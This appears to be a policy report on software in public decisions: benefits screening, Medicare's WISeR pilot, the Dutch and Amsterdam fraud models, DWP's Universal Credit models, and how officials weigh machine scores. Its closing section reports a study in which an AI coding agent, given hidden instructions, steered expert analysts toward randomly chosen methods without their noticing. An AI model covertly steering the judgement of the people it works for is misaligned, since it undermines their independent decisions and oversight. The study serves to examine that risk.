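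Conferences have kept AI further from the decision. For its 2026 meeting, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added an AI-written review to the human ones, but without a score or a recommendation. At the ICLR 2025 conference, the AI commented on the reviews and didn't assess the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 20,000 reviews, in which 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. Feedback of this kind, such as telling a reviewer that a criticism is vague, can improve a decision without recommending an outcome.

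The drawback is the amount of human work. If caseworkers in the benefits office spent ten minutes on each of 100,000 claims a year, they would need nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten full-time jobs. They would spend most of this time granting claims that nobody doubts.

### One-way authority

A public body can save most of that time by giving software *one-way authority*, which lets it approve cases but not refuse them. If the benefits office's software granted 95,000 claims and passed 5,000 to people, reviewing those 5,000 at the same ten minutes each would take about 830 hours, and the investigators could spend far longer on each one.

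California's health insurance law has a rule of this kind. Senate Bill 1120, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), covers insurers that use software to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The bill does not bar the software from approving care, but the software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

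Without the word "delay" in the law, an insurer could comply by having its software put doubtful requests into a queue that nobody got to for weeks. The law also sets a limit of five business days for most decisions made before or during treatment, or 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious danger. It can't easily stop a physician from signing whatever refusal the software suggests. The duty to review and consider the patient's circumstances forbids this, but an inspector would need evidence of how physicians actually worked.

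The EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need a visa divides refusals among more bodies. Under a 2018 regulation, software issues the authorisation if checks against databases and risk rules find no match. If there is a match, staff at Frontex, the EU's border agency, must check that it isn't an error (Marchetti, 2026, *European Union*), and officials in a member state then decide.

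One-way authority depends on approvals being harmless, and often they aren't. A building permit, for example, can harm the neighbours. In the benefits office, any wrong claims among the 95,000 would be paid without a person seeing them, so someone has to check a sample of the approvals too.

It also fails when there isn't enough for everyone. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) presents a model for distributing humanitarian aid under the rule that the system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The model hasn't yet been trained on real data. Suppose it ranks 1,000 households and the budget covers 300. The model has rejected no one, but households ranked below 300 get nothing because of their rank unless the reviewer reads well past that point. When the budget is fixed, a system that only gives advice is safer, and reviewers have to look at the whole list.

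### The WISeR pilot

The US government is testing a form of one-way authority in Medicare, its health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Doctors in traditional Medicare had rarely needed permission before treating someone. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR has required doctors in six states either to get advance approval for certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, or to have their claims reviewed before payment. Private companies carry out the reviews and are encouraged to use AI. According to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a clinician must review every refusal.

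That clinician works for the company. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims still issue the formal approval or denial, but they must follow the company's finding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, therefore concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026) found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. To reach that answer, GAO had to consider who determined the outcome of a claim as well as who formally issued it.

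The companies also earn money from refusals, because CMS pays them a share of what Medicare saves when they turn down a request or claim that doesn't meet its coverage rules. A company loses the payment if the refusal is overturned, gets only one payment per patient for a given treatment however often the doctor reapplies, and bears the cost of reviewing each new attempt. CMS argues that this encourages companies to get the answer right the first time. But a company can still earn money from a wrong refusal if nobody contests it and no audit catches it.

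CMS can also reduce payments for inaccurate or late work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the pilot's records, reports that low quality scores cut a company's payments by only 5–10%. CMS has stronger penalties, including withholding payment and ending the contract, but a company that avoids them can do poor work and still keep at least 90% of its fee for each refusal.

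None of this is inherent in the software. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a government could equally use AI to approve necessary treatment as fast as possible. CMS could have paid a flat fee per review, as proposed in the table for the benefits office, or based payment only on speed and accuracy.

The early results are mixed. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas the company approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after review by a physician. More than half of the requests not approved at first were therefore approved later, which suggests that the physicians' review was more than a formality, but also that many patients waited for treatment they were entitled to. Elsewhere, EFF found that two companies refused over 20,000 requests in three months, and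 that one request went unanswered for 83 days.

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies in the first three months. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Another had sent no decision letters, and a third had sent some that were blank or incomplete. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. Compared with California's rule, the Medicare arrangement lacks an effective ban on delay.

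Patients also went without treatment that nobody had refused. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises a comparison with states outside the pilot. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer of the steroid injections than expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other treatments studied. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers don't yet know how much of the missing care was necessary and how much was the wasteful care the pilot was meant to reduce. Some doctors may have stopped requesting approval, and a count of refusals would miss those cases.

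It isn't even clear to outsiders who decides. In Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, an unnamed engineer says that the AI plays little part and that CMS employees make the final decisions. The head of one of the companies also suggested that CMS had authority over denials. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the rules that GAO examined. If the engineer is right, the pilot is less automated than its critics fear, but patients still can't tell whom to hold responsible.

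The WISeR pilot's future is uncertain. In July 2026 the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had backed a ban on funding it, but the bill containing the ban stalled. The pilot continues under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December.

### A second body's consent

For the most serious outcomes, an office can require two people to agree. The AI Act requires this for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although legislators can waive the rule for policing, migration and border control if they find it disproportionate.

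In the benefits office, cases involving an accusation of fraud or the complete loss of someone's income would be good candidates. If there were 200 such cases a year and the legal officer spent two hours on each, this would add 400 hours of work, about a quarter of a full-time job.

How much protection this gives depends on whether the second person judges the case independently. Suppose the investigator and the legal officer each miss one wrong accusation in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one in 25 will get past both. If the legal officer reads the investigator's conclusion first and always agrees with it, one in five will still get through, and the second review will only add a delay. The legal officer should therefore see the evidence before the score or the investigator's view.

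### Full automation of rule-bound decisions

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed software to decide a case entirely if a legal provision authorises this and the decision involves neither discretion nor room for judgement. An official has discretion when the law says that the office "may" grant something, and room for judgement when the law uses a term such as "suitable" and leaves the office to assess what fits it.

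A separate provision for social benefits is less strict about discretion but requires an official to step in whenever the individual case gives reason to. The office must also consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automated process would miss. Software could compare the cook's declared income with the published ceiling, but if the cook explained that the employer had recorded two months' wages in one month, a person would probably have to look at the case.

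Nešpor, Jareš and Klimentová (2026), in *AI and Public Administration*, accept full automation only if a strict set of conditions is met in full. They require a clear legal basis and a task that involves little discretion and follows rules others can verify. Each decision needs reasons specific to the case, records good enough for a later review, and a guaranteed right to human review. The system has to be assessed before launch and monitored afterwards, and a named official has to stay responsible. They suggest starting with benefits calculated by a formula.

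Robodebt also followed a formula, a very simple one. It would have failed these conditions because averaging had no basis in the law, but someone had to compare the formula with the statute to see that. Government lawyers did so in 2014 and warned against the method, but the scheme went ahead. The safety of rule-bound decisions therefore depends on how much power the person checking the rule has. An office that automates such decisions should need written approval from a lawyer who doesn't answer to the programme's managers.

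### Albania's AI minister

Albania appeared to be giving software far more power than any of these designs does. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that Diella would oversee all public procurement contracts and deliver tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

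Diella's actual work has been much more modest. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services, and after its promotion it addressed parliament in a video. Almost a year later, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described its work on tenders as something Rama said would happen "eventually". Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told the German broadcaster DW that there is no public evidence that it has begun making decisions autonomously. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for the virtual minister, so a person was legally in charge from the start.

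The state agency that built and oversees Diella is under investigation, and IntelliNews reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Better software wouldn't solve this problem with the plan, because the people who choose the model's criteria and data could still take bribes. One-way authority wouldn't help either, because awarding a contract to one bidder means refusing all the others. If Diella is ever used to evaluate tenders, a body with no contracts of its own to award should run it, and officials in a different body should make the awards.

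### What a working challenge needs

To challenge a decision effectively, people first need to know that software was involved, and they should be told this when they receive the decision. In the EU, once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, public bodies will have to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them.

The claimant also needs reasons specific to the case. The CJEU considered what this means for automated decisions in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found she couldn't afford it. She asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached this result, and it cited trade secrecy.

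The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be acceptable to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. National law can't settle the question in advance by exempting all trade secrets.

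For the cook, such an explanation might read: "We checked your claim because your employer reported €3,200 in March and you declared €1,600. Without that difference, we would not have selected it." The cook would then know to ask the employer for a correction. The judgment covers decisions that are solely automated, which since the SCHUFA ruling include decisive scores, but an office can give the same explanation whenever a score contributed to the decision.

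The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains what the UK's safeguards for automated decisions require. People must be able to add information that the organisation missed. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision, the training to understand the system's limits, and access to all the data it used. The organisation normally has one month to act. The affected person must be able to start the review, so random spot checks don't count. The ICO also advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. The tribunal's decisions in 2017 could have alerted Australia's department to such a fault.

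The draft deals with decisions that no person made, so its reviewer is the first person to examine the case. Where an official has already decided, the reviewer should be someone else, preferably with a different manager. WISeR is weak on this point. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and discuss it with a clinician, but the request goes back to the company that refused it. A formal appeal requires a denied claim, and a claim can be filed only after the treatment has been provided without knowing whether Medicare will pay.

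Finally, a challenge has to be able to stop the decision from taking effect. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state ended someone's welfare payments, because a person without other income can't wait for the outcome. California's insurance law requires refusal letters to patients in the state's Medicaid programme to explain how to keep receiving care while they wait for a hearing. EU procurement law similarly requires a public body to wait, normally at least ten days, between choosing a winner and signing the contract, so that losing bidders can object.

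The objection to suspending decisions while they are challenged is the cost. If 1,000 claimants who received €150 a week challenged the loss of their benefit, and each challenge took eight weeks, the office would pay out €1.2 million. It could ask those who lost to repay the money, though it wouldn't recover all of it. Still, it seems fair for the office to bear this cost, because it can shorten the delay by hiring more reviewers, while claimants can do nothing to speed up the process.

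### Must some powers stay with people?

Some lawyers argue that certain public powers should belong to people however good the software becomes. They call this a *reserve of humanity*. Juli Ponce Solé, a Spanish administrative lawyer who has developed the idea, applies it to discretionary decisions because he thinks that making them well requires empathy and that machines have none.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that, whatever machines can do, the people who judge others in a democracy should be open to being judged in the same way. Software that refuses someone housing support will never need that support itself, as an official might, so even a perfectly accurate refusal would not meet this condition. Nešpor and colleagues mention a more practical concern, that full automation could undermine the right to be heard and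 to know who decided.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) doubts that people have good grounds for demanding human decision-makers simply because they are human. Officials are also opaque, biased and often inconsistent, and he thinks a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might protect people better. Nešpor and colleagues cite survey research in which some age groups considered automated decisions fairer than human ones. They recommend a "narrow reserve of humanity" for functions that the state can't delegate, but don't list these functions.

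Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument is much more persuasive for some decisions than for others. A cook whom the office accuses of fraud has good reason to want an official's judgement, while one who gets the full amount within a day, because their income was clearly below the ceiling, has little. It would therefore be sensible to reserve refusals, penalties and discretionary decisions for officials, and leave routine grants to software where the law allows it.

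Reserving refusals for people requires enough staff to investigate the claims. If investigators spend two hours on each of the 5,000 claims that the software doesn't grant, the office needs about six full-time investigators for that work alone. If the legislature funds only two, they have 40 minutes for each claim, including the time it takes to get payslips from an employer.

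## Setting the thresholds and queues that route cases

The number of claims the software sends to investigators partly determines whether they have two hours for each one or 40 minutes. Someone sets that number by choosing a *threshold*, the score above which the office treats a claim differently. People whose claims score above it wait for their money, look for old payslips and answer an investigator's questions, while everyone else gets paid, including those whose claims are wrong. All this happens before anyone decides the claim, so an office can leave every decision to a person and still put most of the burden on a few groups of claimants.

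### Precision, recall and base rate

The *base rate* is the share of all claims that are wrong. In the benefits office it is 2%, or 2,000 claims in 100,000. *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, and *recall* is the share of wrong claims that the software flags.

Suppose the office flags the 5,000 claims with the highest scores, and 800 of them are wrong. Precision is then 800 out of 5,000, or 16%, and recall is 800 out of 2,000, or 40%. The office investigates 4,200 people who claimed correctly, and 1,200 wrong claims remain among the 95,000 it didn't flag. The model still finds about eight times as many wrong claims as random selection would, since 5,000 claims chosen at random would include only about 100 wrong ones.

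The office could also set the threshold higher or lower. The results might look like this:

| Claims checked | Wrong claims found | Precision | Recall | Correct claimants investigated | Wrong claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2,000 | 500 | 25% | 25% | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Top 5,000 | 800 | 16% | 40% | 4,200 | 1,200 |
| Top 10,000 | 1,100 | 11% | 55% | 8,900 | 900 |
| 5,000 at random | 100 | 2% | 5% | 4,900 | 1,900 |

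Precision also depends on the base rate. If only 1% of claims were wrong, and the model still caught 40% of them and flagged the same share of correct claims as before, its precision would fall from 16% to about 9%. An office should therefore be wary of a precision figure that a supplier measured somewhere else.

Compared with random selection, the model spares only 700 correct claimants an investigation, but it has a much larger effect on who gets investigated. With random selection, everyone has a one in twenty chance. Suppose instead that half of the 5,000 flagged claims come from the 10,000 claimants with irregular wages. One in four of them then faces an investigation, compared with one in 36 of everyone else. Even if precision is 16% in both groups, a correct claimant with irregular wages is about nine times as likely to be investigated as a correct claimant with regular wages.

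### The choices behind the queue

The policy unit should set the threshold, because the right level depends on how many correct claimants the office is willing to investigate to find one more wrong claim. At two hours a check, flagging 5,000 claims takes 12.5 hours of work for each wrong claim found. Flagging another 5,000 would find 300 more wrong claims, at about 33 hours each, and would put another 4,700 correct claimants through a check.

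If investigators are simply sent as many claims as they can handle, hiring more of them lowers the threshold without anyone having decided that more people deserve suspicion. The policy unit could also set a minimum score, and investigators with time to spare could check claims at random.

Continuing to pay people while their claims are checked seems the better default here. If a check takes four weeks and payments are €150 a week, stopping them withholds about €2.5 million from the 4,200 people who are owed it. Continuing them pays at most €480,000 to the 800 people whose claims are wrong, and the office can recover some of that. Selecting a claim for a check is also less likely to count legally as a decision if payments continue.

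The balance is different for a one-off payment that a fraudster can take and disappear with. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to screen requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the department pauses a high-risk request until a caseworker has reviewed it. The median delay for requests that caseworkers approved was one day, which is hard to object to. The department's reviews of existing claims demand more of claimants, who have two weeks to send evidence. DWP can suspend their payments if they miss the deadline.

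**What happens to unflagged claims.** The office pays the other 95,000 claims, 1,200 of them wrongly. It may also be paying some people too little, and a model trained to find overpayments won't find them. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) estimates overpayments in Britain in 2025–26 at £9.9 billion, underpayments caused by official mistakes at £1.2 billion, and money claimants missed through their own errors at another £3.7 billion. The office could also use scores to find people it owes money.

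DWP removes the score from each referral and doesn't tell caseworkers whether the model produced the referral. It also mixes in control cases, which must be numerous enough that caseworkers can't safely assume a referral came from the model. Investigators can still be given the evidence when the score is hidden. For example, the benefits office could withhold the cook's score of 0.81 but tell the investigator that the employer reported double wages in March.

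The office needs a limit on how long a claim may wait and a rule for what happens when that time runs out. Investigators who can check 5,000 claims a year get through about 100 a week. If the software sends them 120, the backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 1,000 after 50 weeks, so a new claim waits ten weeks before anyone opens it. If investigators always take the highest score first, some lower-scoring claims may wait indefinitely. The safest rule is to pay the claimant provisionally when the time runs out, because the office then bears the cost of its own backlog.

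### Checking only what the software flags

Offices often retrain their models on the results of investigations. If investigators check only flagged claims, this can create a feedback loop, in which the claims a model flags determine the data it is later trained on.

Suppose shift workers and salaried workers make 50,000 claims each, and 2% of the claims in both groups are wrong. An early model flags 4,000 claims from shift workers and 1,000 from salaried workers, but within each group it does no better than chance. Investigators check the flagged claims and find 80 wrong ones from shift workers and 20 from salaried workers. If the office retrains the model on all 100,000 claims and counts every unchecked claim as correct, its data will contain four times as many recorded errors for shift workers as for salaried workers. The new model will probably flag even more shift workers, so investigators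 will find more errors among them the next year, which will seem to confirm the model's predictions.

The office could retrain the model only on claims that investigators have checked. In this example, the measured error rate would then be the correct 2% for both groups. But the model still couldn't learn about kinds of error it never flags. If salaried workers began hiding income from a second job and nobody checked them, the office's records would show no problem.

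The remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged claims. If 1,200 of the 95,000 unflagged claims are wrong, a sample of 1,000 should contain about 13 wrong ones. By chance it could easily contain as few as 6 or as many as 20, so the office would know only that it was missing between about 600 and 1,900 wrong claims a year. But if the sample contained 40, the office would know that the model was missing far more than it had thought. Thirteen errors are too few to compare groups of claimants, which would take a larger sample or several years of results.

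Checking the sample would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one person works full-time in a year. If investigators had to drop the 1,000 lowest-scoring flagged claims to make time, they might miss up to 100 wrong claims to find 13 in the sample. Most people in the sample will have claimed correctly, so the office should keep paying everyone in it during the check and tell them that it chose them at random.

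DWP takes random samples for its yearly estimates of fraud and error, and the benefits it sampled for 2025–26 made up 91% of its benefit spending. It also feeds the results of caseworkers' reviews back into the advances model, which can create a loop. As a safeguard, it sends caseworkers a random sample of requests the model rated low-risk.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

During much of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to search for fraudulent childcare benefit claims. Cofone writes in *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning* that the algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims but had no information about why a claim scored high. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

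A reviewer who doesn't know why a claim is in the queue has to check everything or assume there was a good reason. When a claim in this queue contained a small mistake, the tax authority often demanded the whole benefit back, which left some families with debts of tens of thousands of euros.

The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each. Later that year, the country's data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data in unlawful and discriminatory ways.

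### Amsterdam's Smart Check

An obvious response is to remove nationality from the model. Amsterdam did this and much more when it developed Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. City staff had been selecting doubtful applications and passing them to investigators, who could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. Smart Check took over the selection. It scored each application on 15 pieces of information, none of them explicitly about gender or ethnic background, and sent every application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator.

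The city wanted to investigate fewer people and have a larger share of the investigations lead to a rejection. It also let outsiders examine the results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws on the model's code and on tests that the city ran for the journalists. These were the results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
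|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken. If the true rate of problems differs between groups, making a model fairer by one of these measures generally makes it less fair by another. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. That seems a sensible choice for a routing tool, since the measure counts the people who bear that burden.

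The model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western applicants as Western ones. To correct this bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to cases in which a Western applicant had needed investigating or a non-Western applicant had not, and less weight to the rest. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged the two groups at nearly equal rates.

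The city then used the new version on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem hardly improved. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

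A difference in base rates probably explains part of the failure. More than half of the past cases in the training data were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas staff had flagged only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for real applications. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations, but wouldn't necessarily have removed the new bias.

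Amsterdam had followed emerging best practices and spent a great deal of time and money on the project, according to a joint account by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw. Even so, only a pilot on live applications showed that the model didn't work. But the city had limited the pilot to three months, measured the results and was willing to stop.

### The UK's Universal Credit models

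DWP has used its advances model since May 2022. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the model scores almost a million requests a year. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP initially kept the analysis private and said that it raised no immediate concerns about discrimination.

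DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fuller assessment published in July, covers the year to March 2025. It compares groups of people by how likely the model was to flag them and how likely caseworkers were to reject their flagged requests. A figure of 1 means that a group had the same likelihood as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag led to rejection |
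|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure for people aged 66 and over was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test, because too few of the people flagged had answered its optional equality questions.

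The results for people aged 55–65 are clearly bad. The model flagged them almost three times as often as people aged 35–44, and its flags against them were right a little over half as often. The result for non-UK nationals depends on the measure, as it did in Amsterdam. Flags against them were about as likely to be right as flags against UK nationals, but non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to be flagged wrongly, which is unfair by the measure Amsterdam chose.

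DWP considers a result good if both figures are above 1 or both are below it. This test seems too lenient. Couples pass because both their figures are below 1, yet the model flagged them almost as often as it flagged single people, and its flags on couples were right only about a quarter as often.

The department said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, and kept using it in the meantime. In August 2026 the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, closed an inquiry into possible nationality bias without further action. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP had assured it, through classified information, that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. That is weak reassurance, because a model can treat nationalities differently without using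 nationality, as Smart Check did. New figures from the retrained model would be better evidence.

Numbers on how DWP routes claims are also hard to get. In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The minister replied that the department doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. This can be literally true of a model that sends requests to a caseworker for review, but people who have to wait and supply more evidence may not notice the difference.

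In November 2026 DWP was testing another AI model, this time to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department says that staff will make all the decisions, but it is handing AI the choice of whom to review.

### The case for targeting

DWP argues that the alternatives to targeting are worse. If it checked nobody, fraudsters would take advantage. In an 18-month period before the model existed, it received around 100,000 fraudulent claims for advances, worth an estimated £100–150 million. If it checked everybody, honest claimants would have to do more and wait longer. DWP used to require every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance, according to its entry in a public register of algorithms, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. For most people, being scored without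 hearing about it is surely less trouble than attending an appointment.

Targeting can also be more accurate and less biased than the process it replaces. DWP found that the advances model was 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a control sample. Before its pilot, the City of Amsterdam argued that Smart Check would choose cases better and treat groups more equally than staff did. The pilot didn't confirm this, but the staff's selections had been biased too, with women more likely than men to face an unnecessary investigation. An office that rejects a biased model still has to check that its staff are less biased.

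The financial benefits are less certain. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a DWP estimate that algorithms for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. So far the advances model has directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests, according to a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official (Schofield, 2025, in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). He argues that the department's controls as a whole have prevented much more. But he says DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure exactly how many advance requests are fraudulent, so nobody can calculate the model's recall precisely.

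The reviews of existing claims have saved far more, an estimated £581 million by March 2025, at a cost of about £358 million. DWP has chosen most of these claims with fairly simple rules and a few at random. In 2024–25 it completed 924,000 reviews and found something wrong in about 20% of them, so it found nothing wrong in roughly 740,000.

A random sample of claims for the department's annual statistics found errors in 24%, which would suggest the targeting was worse than chance. DWP objects that the two figures aren't comparable, because the statistics include any error of 10p or more, whereas reviewers look for larger ones. According to its own analysis, targeting finds about 12 percentage points more error. The National Audit Office reports both figures without reconciling them. DWP could settle the question during the trial of its new model by having the same staff review both the claims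 the model selects and a random group, counting errors the same way in each.

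## How officials decide once they have seen a machine's score

DWP hides its model's score from caseworkers, but many offices show officials a score or recommendation and trust them to judge the case themselves. Researchers have tested how well people do this in online experiments and in real courts, universities and child-protection offices. In some studies the software barely changed people's decisions, while in others people adopted its assessment most of the time and later described it as their own.

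An official who sees a recommendation can err by following wrong advice, rejecting right advice, or following advice about some groups of people more readily than advice about others. Researchers call the third error *selective adherence*.

Suppose the benefits office's software recommends refusing its 5,000 highest-scoring claims, of which 800 are wrong and 4,200 are correct. Investigators reject 200 of the 800 right recommendations, so the office pays 200 claims it should have refused. They also accept a tenth of the 4,200 mistaken ones, so 420 people lose money they are owed. Half of the 4,200 correct claimants have irregular wages, and their share of the losses depends on whether investigators are equally careful with everyone:

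| | Irregular wages | Regular wages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims that the software recommends refusing | 2,100 | 2,100 | 4,200 |
| Refused, if investigators accept 10% in both groups | 210 | 210 | 420 |
| Refused, if they accept 15% and 5% | 315 | 105 | 420 |

Investigators override about 80% of the recommendations in both cases, so the office couldn't tell the two cases apart by its override rate. The remedies can also conflict. Training that made investigators more suspicious of the software might save some of the 420 people, but investigators would probably also pay more than 200 wrong claims.

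### Admissions officers and two competing scores

Giving real applicants false low scores to test officials would be unethical. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a study at a highly selective US university. They built two models that used the university's past decisions to predict an applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. Both used the same method, but one was trained on a single year of applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they gave different scores to 73% of applicants. In the 2022 admissions round, admissions officers read 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

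The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. About 4.4% got in when officers saw the higher score, and about 4.0% when they saw the lower one. A difference that small could easily be chance. If officers were relying on the score, the difference should also have grown steadily as the gap between the scores widened, but it didn't.

Across all applications, people with higher scores were much more likely to get in, but an auditor could not conclude from this alone that the scores influenced the decisions. The models had learned from earlier admissions decisions, so they were predicting what officers would probably have done anyway. High agreement between officials and software can therefore mean that the software influences the officials, or only that it imitates them well. Lee and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations because they had randomised the score.

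The result is less reassuring than it looks. The data rule out an average effect of more than about one percentage point, but only 4% of applicants get in, so a one-point increase would raise their chances by a quarter. Most of the applicants the models disagreed about had little chance of getting in with either score. However, the researchers also looked separately at applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model and found no consistent effect there either.

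Both models were also reasonable. The experiment can't show whether officers ignored the score or took it seriously but disregarded small differences. If they took it seriously, a badly faulty model could still have swayed them.

The university had also limited the score to helping officers decide which applications to read early or look at again, and it didn't use a cut-off to remove anyone. The officers had recommendation letters that the models hadn't used, and their profession expects them to exercise judgement. Lee and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, but didn't vary them to find out. They warn against treating the result as a general endorsement of putting a human in the loop.

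### Analysts and their AI agent

Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, published a trial in October 2026 that had a very different result. Its *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* starts from the usual assumption that when experts work with an AI agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the choices that matter. The full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tests this on 50 professionals who specialise in estimating the effects of programmes from data.

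Each of them used Claude's coding agent to study an advisory service at a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended expanding the service or ending it. On the way they had to make four choices about method, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare farms by adjusting for their differences, or by how much each group changed over time;
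- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service;
- whether every farm should count equally or larger producers should count for more.

The analysts didn't know that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, leave the data unaltered, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

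The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In other words, they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Analysts who had picked an option before seeing the agent's were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the two differed than if they matched.

The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations, chosen at random. This had a smaller effect, about 17 points, which could have been chance. But its preferences on the four questions of method alone predicted 82% of the analysts' final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. So the agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through the steps that led to it. The prediction analysis was exploratory, as the researchers hadn't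 committed to it in advance.

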